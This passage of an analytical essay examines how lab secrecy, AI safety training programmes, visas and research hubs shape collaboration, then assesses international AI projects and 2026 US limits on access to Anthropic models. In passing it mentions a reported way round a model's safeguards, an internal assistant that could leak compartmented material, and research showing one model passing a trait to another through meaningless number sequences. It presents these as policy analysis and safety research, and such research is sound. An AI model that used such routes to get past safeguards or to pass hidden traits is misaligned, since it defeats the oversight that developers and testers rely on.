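This example favours compartments because Dr Chen already knows what to ask. Distance seems to do the most harm when people don't know what to ask. She might notice from a colleague's chart that the recipe fails on the sort of data she is about to buy. At level 5 she would never see the chart, even if her colleague worked across the street. On this project she would be more cut off from him than a San Francisco researcher is from a London colleague with access to the same files.

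### How much of the benefit survives

How much collaboration a lab loses by compartmentalizing its secrets depends on where it draws the boundaries. At the American retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, all the extra feedback from sitting together came from an engineer's own teammates. A lab that gave each team its own room and its own compartment could keep that benefit, along with most of the teaching of junior staff. But the compartments would block many reviewers from other teams, who wrote about half of all comments at the retailer.

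Compartments would hinder new collaborations more. On the Jussieu campus in Paris, most of the collaborations that arose from proximity were between labs whose research had little in common, and compartments keep such researchers apart. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Separating researchers to protect secrets could lower their output. Jin and colleagues found that a 10% increase in the number of inventors at a firm is associated with about 2% more output per inventor on one estimate and about 5% on another. If a lab split its researchers into four equal compartments with no contact between them, each researcher would have a quarter as many people to learn from. By a rough calculation, output per researcher would then fall by about a quarter on the first estimate and by half on the second,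 assuming that the association comes entirely from colleagues exchanging ideas and holds for so large a change.

The real loss should be much smaller, because some of a big firm's advantage comes from equipment, money and reputation, which compartments don't affect. Summaries also pass between compartments, and a lab would close off only its most sensitive projects. But even a small loss is a reason to use compartments sparingly, because a lab that expects to be two months ahead of its rivals could lose that lead by slowing its own research.

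A lab might lose much less by cutting contact with other companies. Jin and colleagues tracked the same firms over time and found no clear benefit from having more inventors at other companies in the same city. The studies of chance meetings and patent citations suggest that useful ideas do pass between firms, so the lab would probably give up something. It would still have San Francisco's large labour market, specialised suppliers and nearby investors, none of which requires staff to discuss their work with competitors.

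A lab could allow free discussion inside and forbid it outside. Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own work required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different divisions could discuss the whole project. The town was isolated, and the army censored its mail. The laboratory finished the bombs in little more than two years. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the open discussions gave him more to pass on.

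Los Alamos also had advantages that an AI lab doesn't. Its scientists accepted isolation because of the war, and they had no rival employer nearby. An AI company that read its researchers' mail and told them where to live would quickly lose them to competitors that didn't.

A distributed lab relies on visits to keep its offices in touch. The travel limits at RAND's top levels could cut those visits while compartments also restricted what staff could say on calls. At level 4 the lab would probably do best to give each office whole projects so that few secrets had to cross between cities, though the two offices would then gain little from belonging to the same company.

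AI agents could ease this trade-off by letting smaller teams do the same work, so that a lab could share each secret with fewer people without leaving a compartment short of staff. But the agents could also leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show an employee material from a compartment she isn't cleared for. At level 4, they would ban assistants that run outside the lab's own systems.

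Written instructions and logs make agents' work easier to follow from another city, but they also record know-how that used to be only in people's heads. This makes the know-how much easier to steal, so labs that rely heavily on agents may have to guard their research logs almost as closely as their weights.

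## How people enter AI safety research

Rules that separate teams within a lab hardly affect newcomers to AI safety research, because most of them start outside the labs and work with publicly available models. AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended and working out what happens inside them. Newcomers usually learn it through short programmes run by charities and labs, and most of the full-time programmes are in Berkeley or London. These programmes have some of the best records of who gets in and where they go next, but the records aren't enough to determine whether people need to be in those cities.

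### From a first course to a job

Many people start with a course or a university group. BlueDot Impact, based in London, runs introductory courses. ARENA, which James Fox describes as a four-to-five-week bootcamp, teaches the machine-learning engineering that safety research needs. Both have worked out of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that opened in September 2023 and has also housed small research organisations.

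The next step is usually a research project with a mentor. SPAR, the largest online programme, is part-time, at five to 20 hours a week for three months. It takes undergraduates as well as professionals and doesn't require research experience. Many people then do a full-time fellowship. MATS runs in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent organisations. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks writing a paper. The research centre Constellation runs the five-month Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. For people more interested in policy, GovAI hosts year-long visitors and opened a London office in 2025.

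Those who stay in the field work at independent organisations such as Redwood Research and METR in Berkeley or Apollo Research in London, at frontier labs, or at government institutes such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. Some start new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

People don't always take these steps in order, and some take the same kind of step twice. For Astra's strategy and governance stream, Constellation looks for people with experience in the field, such as MATS alumni.

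### Places, selection and pay

Of the programs that train AI safety researchers, MATS has published the most about its admissions. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers that summer, or about one for every 18 applicants.

Selection among MATS applicants is partly luck. MATS (2026) analyzed five cohorts and found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on the CodeSignal coding test helped to predict who got in but had no relation to the ratings, and MATS recommends giving the test less weight. But mentors rate only the people who were admitted, who tended to score well, so the ratings can't show how low scorers would have done. Average ratings also stayed between 7.2 and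 7.5 out of 10, even though the number of applicants varied widely between cohorts. MATS takes this as a sign that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does, though mentors may be rating people relative to others in the same cohort.

Online places are becoming almost as scarce. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for the programme's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people, or about one in 12. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

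The table gives each programme's format, its latest intake and its own account of what participants did next.

| Programme | Format | Intake | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Full-time for 10–12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London | About 120 offers from 2,210 applications | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | Full-time for four months, in Berkeley or London, or remotely | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
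| Astra | Five months in person in Berkeley | Not given | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| SPAR | Part-time for three months, online | Over 500 places expected, from 6,000 applications | About 80 people from all of Kairos's programmes have full-time safety roles |

The full-time programmes pay their participants. MATS will pay $6,400 a month in its winter 2027 cohort, plus housing, meals and travel. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month. Anthropic also spends about $15,000 a month on computing for each fellow, so a four-month place costs it at least $125,000. Before MATS raised its stipend, Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Kairos has not published a cost per person for SPAR but says each extra participant costs little.

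### Why the employment figures can't be compared

On these figures, MATS seems far better than SPAR at getting people into the field. Two recent SPAR rounds had more than 700 mentees in total, so even if all 80 people Kairos found had come through those rounds, only about one in nine mentees would have a full-time safety job, compared with eight in ten at MATS.

These placement rates are hard to compare because the programmes admit different people and count jobs differently. A second-year undergraduate who gives SPAR five hours a week may not want a job for years. MATS admits about one in 18 applicants, and its fellows stop other work for three months. Many of them would probably have found safety jobs without it. Kairos included only people whose jobs its staff could confirm, at organisations that met what it calls a relatively high bar. Anthropic counts only people who joined Anthropic,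 so its 35% excludes fellows who went to AISI. When someone does SPAR, then MATS, then Astra, all three can count the same job.

Surveys of former participants are also biased because successful people are more likely to answer. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 123 of roughly 450 replied, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. The answers are more useful on how the programme helped. Thirty-two respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Of these benefits, connections depend most on attending in person. A remote mentor can also write a reference, and a well-known programme improves a CV wherever it takes place.

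MATS provides better evidence because it ran in-person and remote formats for similar people in 2024, when 36 fellows continued their research for four months after the ten-week main programme. MATS reports that 45% worked at LISA in London, 11% at a shared office in Berkeley and 45% remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Three quarters published their work in some form. Of 18 people who answered a survey five months later, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job.

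MATS didn't break these results down by location. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the groups were small and people had chosen where to work. Someone who stays home because she can't get a visa may also find it harder to get a job afterwards. The remote fellows had already spent ten weeks in the main programme, so at best the comparison would show whether people can keep working remotely once they know their colleagues. Chen and colleagues' work on separated teams suggests they often can. The comparison couldn't show how a beginner who had never met her mentor would do.

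The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers desks at Constellation but also lets fellows work remotely. Comparing the results of the two groups would reflect differences between the people who chose each option, as well as any effect of location. OpenAI could avoid this by asking fellows who would accept either option to let a lottery decide.

### The experience employers ask for

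Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. In the 2024 MATS survey, most fellows worried about meeting employers' technical requirements, and several said top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and then did. One person joined a lab in a technical job unrelated to safety.

Wu and colleagues found that technical job postings at US frontier labs required an average of 5.5 years of experience in June 2026, compared with 1.6 at Chinese labs. Much of that difference comes from how Chinese companies recruit. Nearly 20% of engineering openings at Chinese labs were for students and new graduates, and Wu and colleagues counted these as requiring no experience. Among postings that stated a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, so a gap of about two years is a safer estimate. China's government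 pushes universities to place graduates through campus recruitment, while Wu and colleagues note that a US company that hires only inexperienced people may break the law.

These averages cover technical jobs of all kinds. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had senior titles such as director or head of a team. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

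The sample is too small to describe the whole field. According to the *Coverage roster* (2026), one company, Goodfire, had 24 of the openings, and the count left out Redwood Research, GovAI and others whose job pages a program couldn't read. Some jobs are also never advertised. Still, eight organisations with four junior openings can't hire many of the roughly 120 people in a single MATS cohort, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

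Lab fellowships offer a way round the experience requirement. Anthropic tells applicants they need no doctorate, published papers or previous machine-learning work. It doesn't promise fellows a job, but more than a third of past fellows went on to full-time jobs there. A four-month project lets Anthropic watch someone work, which is better evidence than years on a CV. Some of those hires probably already had plenty of experience, because the programme began in early 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and was aimed at mid-career technical professionals.

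The field may now need generalists more than researchers. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage was of people who can run projects, organise events and start organisations. MATS has since added a track for founders and people who build up the field, and Constellation has started a residency for generalists in Berkeley.

### Visas and rent

Immigration rules also affect who can take these places. MATS explains that the United States typically limits foreign visitors to three months, while Britain allows them up to six months for independent research. A 12-week fellowship in Berkeley fits within the American limit, but a four-month extension doesn't, which is one reason the extension was based mainly in London. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS also offered London to fellows who couldn't get an American visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*.

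Remote programs can still restrict where people work. According to *AI Safety Fellow*, Anthropic's fellows can work remotely only from the United States, Britain or Canada. A researcher in Bangalore who can't move to one of those countries can still join SPAR, whose autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees in 55 countries, according to Kairos.

Staying in the United States for a job is harder than visiting. American employers bring in many skilled foreigners on the H-1B visa, and in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend his order (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

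The administration then tried two other ways to keep the fee. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a $103,265 charge through the ordinary rulemaking process, with public comments open until 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). Trump also extended the original requirement to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The court order still blocked the requirement at that point (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026), so the extension had no immediate effect on employers.

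If either version takes effect, it will burden small safety organisations much more than labs. Kairos advertises generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000 a year, so the fee could nearly double the cost of a foreign recruit's first year. A frontier lab could easily afford it. The fee would push foreign safety researchers who want to work in America towards the labs or out of the country.

Britain has several visas for longer stays. A Skilled Worker visa requires a job with a licensed sponsor and a minimum salary. The Global Talent visa is for established or promising researchers and requires no job offer, though most applicants need an endorsement. The High Potential Individual visa is for recent graduates of certain leading foreign universities and also requires no job offer. The last two suit people who plan to live on a research grant, as a third of the MATS respondents were doing in late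 2024.

Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the study of remote teams, told Physics Magazine that his findings support more open immigration (*Disruptive Discoveries More Likely between Scientists Who Meet Face to Face*). Young scientists who have to go home after their studies tend to do supporting work for distant teams.

The cost of living is a smaller barrier for fellows than for staff. MATS pays for fellows' housing, but anyone who then takes a job in the Bay Area has to find a home in one of the most expensive places in the world. Kairos pays generalists there up to $200,000, 38% more than the top of its base range. At the top of each range, an organisation with a fixed grant could employ four people on base pay for about the cost of three in Berkeley. Kairos pays more than the base range in London, Boston, New York and Washington too, though London still seems cheaper for employers than the Bay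 Area. Anthropic's British stipend of £2,310 a week is worth about a fifth less than its American one.

### The argument for hubs

Defenders of the hubs say beginners need to see their mentors every day and safety researchers need to be near the labs whose systems they study. Constellation doesn't allow remote participation in its *Visiting Fellowship*. It expects fellows to be in its Berkeley building at least three days a week on average, because it considers working alongside more than 100 researchers and experts one of the program's main benefits.

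The best evidence on beginners comes from outside AI safety. Junior engineers at the American retailer lost the most feedback when their teams stopped sitting together, and junior authors on remote scientific teams were less involved in conceiving research with senior authors. New safety researchers are in a similar position because they have to learn which experiments are worth running and often can't tell when they have made a mistake.

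Beginners don't always use their chances to work alongside others. Of the MATS fellows who signed up for desks at LISA in 2024, 58% worked there regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly at all. Some fellows already in the United States preferred to work on their own rather than at the Berkeley office.

The claim that safety researchers need to be near the labs rests mostly on personal accounts. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one member writes that it met its first full-time research hire in the office and that introductions through LISA made it far easier to work with government and other labs. LISA chose which testimonials to publish, so they don't show how common such benefits are. But these benefits resemble those Catalini found on the Jussieu campus, where proximity mattered mainly for finding partners.

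Being near a lab doesn't give outsiders access to its internal models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI's fellows receive credits to use its public models but can't see its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also rely mostly on open models and public access, which was enough to build the TASTE benchmark and to show that one model can pass a trait to another through apparently meaningless number sequences. Someone in Nairobi could run the same experiments, but she would lack a mentor who knows from unpublished work which experiments are worth running, though a mentor can share only part of that knowledge with outsiders.

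Kairos, which mostly works online, has also come to value meeting in person. It ran or planned six short workshops between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each, and says such workshops are the best way it knows to move people who already know about AI safety into full-time work. Kairos gives no figures for this claim, and people willing to spend several days at a workshop may already be close to changing career. Still, it has less reason than Constellation to exaggerate the value of meeting in person, and the Harvard experiment found that even one evening together led to more joint grant applications.

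### The argument against hubs

Critics say hubs shut out capable people, narrow the range of opinion and tie safety researchers to the labs they are supposed to assess.

The strongest evidence is that hubs exclude people. At the end of the 2024 MATS extension, between 30% and 50% of the fellows surveyed raised visa or location problems, including few opportunities outside the Bay Area and no research community at home in countries such as India. Only 16 people answered, most based at LISA, so people who couldn't travel at all are probably missing. Because applications predict performance poorly, hubs must also be turning away some people who would have done better than those they accept.

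It is harder to show that hubs narrow opinion. People who regularly eat lunch together may well come to agree about which risks matter, and labs that became neighbours in Paris did gradually draw on more of the same literature. Insiders also have an advantage in admissions. In MATS's analysis, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other kinds of reference, but they added little to predictions of fellows' later performance once other information was taken into account. Kairos is now building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. It could help employers notice people far from Berkeley, but it could also spread one organisation's poor opinion of a candidate to all the others. Candidates can see their records and withdraw from the database.

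Some of this sameness comes from sharing a funder, though, and would remain if everyone worked from home. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years and funds MATS. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave LISA £563,600. A funder this influential can shape which questions researchers ask, wherever they work.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the employers of its first cohort, alongside METR, AISI and CAISI, which test those companies' models. People who trained together can therefore end up on both sides of an evaluation. A friend at the lab may help an evaluator by telling her which tests would be informative, but the friendship also gives her a reason to soften a harsh finding, particularly if she hopes to work at the lab, where the pay is usually higher.

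Nobody has shown that evaluators with financial ties to labs or friends who work there are more lenient. One could check whether evaluators who later joined a lab had written milder reports about it than colleagues who didn't. The financial tie has little to do with distance, because Anthropic pays a fellow working from home in Toronto much as it pays one in Berkeley. Only the friendships depend on living nearby, so moving safety organisations out of San Francisco would weaken them. A ban on joining a lab soon after evaluating it would more directly address the incentive to be lenient.

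A commenter on Kairos's announcement raised a related worry, that training more safety researchers may help companies build powerful AI faster. Another commenter, who runs a university safety group, replied that safety is so neglected that training one safety researcher is probably worth it even if the programme also produces one capabilities researcher. The first commenter then supposed that progress needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If safety researchers are the scarcer of the two, even a programme that sends equal numbers into each kind of work could speed up progress. MATS found that only three of the people who had finished its programme before the winter of 2023–24 were working on capabilities, but such counts can't settle the question, because a safety team inside a lab can also make the lab's products easier to sell.

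Beginners and organisations can both mix in-person and remote work instead of choosing between Berkeley and working entirely online. Beginners could spend their first months in the same place as their mentors and then continue the project from home, as nearly half of the 2024 MATS group did. Kairos is centred in the Bay Area, but most of its work is remote, and the whole team meets three times a year.

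## Whether international AI research projects can work

Governments that want to do AI research together must choose, as training programmes do, between bringing people to one place and letting them work where they live. They also have to agree on the place, the budget and who may see the results. Their proposals range from a laboratory with staff from many countries to a report whose authors stay at their own universities.

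The evidence suggests, as a working rule, that distance hinders collaboration most when people are forming ideas and least when they are doing tasks that are already specified. That evidence covers scientists, product designers and software engineers, few of whom needed a treaty to work together, so the rule needs checking against existing international projects. The table lists four kinds of project, starting with the one that most needs people to be near each other.

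| Kind of project | Example | What people do in one place | What they do at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared site | CERN, near Geneva | Run the accelerators and assemble the detectors | Build detector parts and analyse data |
| Consortium of national sites | RAISE, the EU's "virtual institute" | Each institute's own research | Everything except occasional meetings |
| Network running joint tests | The international network of AI safety institutes | Meet to agree methods | Run each institute's share of the tests |
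| Shared reports and standards | The International AI Safety Report | Very little | Draft and review the text |

### CERN and ITER

Governments took about five years to create CERN, the particle-physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, and about eight to get its first accelerator running. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve countries signed the founding convention in 1953, it took effect in September 1954, and the accelerator started in 1957.

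Physicists go to Geneva because the accelerators are there, but they do much of their work elsewhere. Institutes in dozens of countries built parts for ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN's main collider, and shipped them to Geneva for assembly. Some 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries store and process the collider's data, and CERN supplies about a fifth of the computing.

This division fits the rule, since a workshop in another country can make a part from an agreed drawing. Analysing the data is less routine, yet scattered teams did it well enough to find the Higgs boson in 2012. Theorists had predicted the particle in 1964, so the physicists at least knew what they were looking for.

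ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a less encouraging example. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, but the members did not sign the agreement to build it until 2006. They first hoped to switch it on in 2016 and now plan to start research in 2034.

From 1992 to 1998 a joint team designed the reactor at three sites, in San Diego, Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan. The rule predicts trouble here, because people form most of their ideas at the design stage. The members found the design too expensive, the United States left, and the others agreed on a smaller reactor in 2001. But the first design was expensive mainly because the reactor was so big, and a team in a single building might have produced the same design.

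ITER's members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, partly so that their own industries learn to make them. Clear specifications should make this work easy to divide among countries, but only if factories meet them and someone notices early when they don't. In 2022, ITER announced that the edges of some sections of the reactor's steel vessel didn't match the specified dimensions, so workers couldn't weld them together as planned.

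Staff at CERN and ITER have to assemble and maintain equipment on site, while AI researchers can use chips over a network. The case for a single "CERN for AI" site would therefore rest only on the benefits of working in person. The evidence for these benefits is modest for breakthroughs and stronger for teaching beginners, though a shared campus would probably do little for beginners whose teams were split between buildings.

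### Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI"

Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, as saying in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", but argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of one. The main result so far is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described it as a virtual institute, envisioned as a "CERN for AI", that would begin with five pilot funding topics.

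The European Commission launched the pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. The Commission promised to bring together resources for developing AI and applying it to problems such as cancer treatment (*Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*, 2025). RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for scientists to advise it (*Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

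RAISE uses CERN's name for publicity but has no shared building. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes a call for a consortium of leading European institutes to pilot RAISE's research on AI itself. Each institute has its own legal structure, premises and research teams, so RAISE is a group of national sites with a common budget.

*The RAISE trilemma*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the Commission was trying to do too much at once and should choose between giving academics computing power, funding risky projects in the style of the American agency ARPA, and building a frontier lab with its own staff. Yet the centre also proposes a central hub for foundational research with a network of programmes across the continent, each with a defined mission. This is close to what the working rule recommends, because people would form ideas at the hub and do specified work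 elsewhere. In practice, the programmes would also need people who could form ideas without asking the hub.

The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes giving Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models. It attributes Europe's lag mainly to low investment and a fragmented market, which a shared building would not fix. Still, a large employer might change where people work if it offered European researchers who now go to San Francisco a comparable job at home.

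Speed is a bigger weakness. Most of RAISE's funding calls go through Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, so the money may not arrive, or projects start, until 2028–29 (Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*). That would be three or four years after von der Leyen's speech, nearly as long as CERN's founders took to create the organisation. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, so the plan for a lab that takes five years to open may no longer make sense by then.

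European countries have also agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a joint lab for frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the public-private venture will have over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. If it keeps to that date, it will be much faster than RAISE. Its founders will have to choose between one site and several, and member states that pay for a lab usually want part of it at home.

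### Dividing research among national sites

Britain is trying a small version of the consortium within one country. In June 2026 UKRI, the government's research funder, announced two AI labs that will share up to £60 million. University College London leads one, which will develop open-source models with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Oxford leads the other, which will look for ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing. Each lab gets about £8 million at first, and UKRI planned to assess both in the autumn before releasing the rest. Staged funding suits remote research because the funder can check whether the universities are really working together before it commits the full amount.

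Companies also form international groups, and can do it faster than governments. The Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, creating a group worth about $20 billion, and is moving to a larger London office for up to 100 people (Young 2026, *Cohere triples its London base*). Cohere's management can decide which city works on what, whereas a consortium of governments has to negotiate this.

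The rule suggests giving each site whole projects, so that researchers rarely have to work out unfinished ideas across borders. But this could be unfair to smaller countries. Lin and colleagues found that junior members of remote teams were less involved in conceiving the research, and smaller countries could end up in the same position. If the site with the most chips and the best-known scientists set the questions, the others would label data and run tests. Their governments would be paying to train people for supporting roles, and might leave the project.

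### Joint testing by safety institutes

Testing an existing model is easier to divide than designing a new one. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members, which don't include China, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

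The network's 2025 multilingual exercise is an example of how participants divide the work. Singapore led it, and institutes and other bodies in eight other places took part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as violent crime and privacy. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers. Having participants in different places helped, since the institute that needed Kiswahili speakers could find them in Kenya.

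The models' safeguards varied by language, but the participants also found that they had specified the task too loosely. They concluded that they needed clearer guidelines for the human reviewers and translations that took account of local culture. When reviewers in different countries interpret a vague instruction differently, the differences in their judgments can be mistaken for differences in the model's behavior. Colleagues working in the same place would probably have resolved the ambiguity quickly.

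Shared software can reduce such confusion. Britain's AISI offers a free testing framework called Inspect, which lets an institute in Tokyo run a test exactly as its inventor in London wrote it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including in the United States. Software is less useful for deciding what to test next. A British-Canadian agreement of October 2026 includes plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Of the two, the exchanges would probably help more with choosing new tests.

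The institutes needed no one's permission to test open-weight models, but a joint test of a closed American model before its release would need the consent of the developer and, as events in 2026 showed, the US government.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report depends less on contributors working in the same place than the other projects do. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared six months later, in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, a panel with members from some 30 countries advises them, and AISI in London provides the secretariat. China nominated a member of the panel, so the report has reached further across the political divide than the testing network has.

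The rule predicts that such a project will work, and it has. Contributors summarise published research, which they can read anywhere, and they have a clear specification and a deadline. The first version took six months, far less time than projects at CERN or ITER take. But this is an easy test, because the work doesn't require new discoveries and there is no onsite team of similar experts to compare it with. Keeping up with the pace of AI has been difficult, and the project published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report was going out of date.

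### What rivals could study together

Researchers can write a report without revealing secrets, but most joint research carries some risk of exposing them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which topics the United States and China could work on together without harming their own security. It considers four dangers for each topic: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

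They judged two areas most suitable. The first is verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system or the chips that trained it. Both sides would need this for any agreement, and each would trust a method more if its own scientists had helped design it. The second is shared protocols, such as a common procedure for handling a dangerous incident, which labs can write without revealing how they train models.

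Evaluations are riskier to work on jointly. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions that a weapon-maker would find useful. If a test exposes a weakness in one side's model, the other side learns how to attack it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises a different problem because understanding a model better can also help engineers improve it.

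Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals. Officials can share a simple device by describing the general idea, but a complex one requires engineers to work together long enough to pass on tacit knowledge. That takes trust and may reveal other information. By that reasoning, rivals could share an incident protocol by email, but they would need months in one laboratory to build tamper-proof chip monitoring together.

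American and Chinese scientists already publish AI research together. Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index found that the two countries' joint AI publications had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and were about two and a half times as numerous as those of the next pair, Britain and China. But they grew only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth in the series. *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (AlShebli et al., 2024) analysed five million AI papers and found that joint work remained a small share of both countries' output.

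Joint US-China papers had more impact than similar papers by either country alone. Collaboration may not be the cause, since stronger scientists find foreign partners more easily. AlShebli and colleagues' more useful finding is that scientists who moved between the two countries often kept working with people in the country they had left. This fits Catalini's evidence that proximity matters mostly for finding partners. If so, China's limits on foreign travel by AI staff would do little damage at first but much more in ten years, when the scientists who met in the 2010s retire without successors.

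### Foreign access to American models in 2026

Allies can lose access to each other's work too. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026), an article in the British magazine Business Matters, described the British government lobbying the White House for an exemption from an American export ban. The headline is accurate about Britain but easy to misread, because Americans had no access either for most of the time Britain was cut off.

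According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

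The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. AISI had helped test those safeguards before the launch, but Britain was still not exempted. Washington's answer to the request was "zero chance" (Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

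On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), after a 19-day interruption.

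A second dispute, in the autumn, concerned testers rather than customers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Politico report of 24 September, said the White House wanted the two companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters repeated the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), without confirmation from the White House or the companies.

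Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real gap may have been longer. By 18 September, Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, was already discussing a *Financial Times* report from the week before that Anthropic hadn't offered AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1. Officials suspected that the American government was involved, but nobody has shown this.

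British customers have had access to the June models since July, and American companies may again show AISI new models before release, but AISI has no legal power to make them do so. In July, a British parliamentary committee drew the broader lesson that foreign powers could remove scientists' access to key technologies (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026)). The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI companies, but that is small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier.

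The most worrying possibility for an international research project is that the host government could bar a lab's foreign staff from the lab's own models in an evening. British or Indian researchers at a shared site in California could then be unable to work the next morning. Partners would want the host to give up that power in a treaty before they sent anyone.

### Checking an agreement

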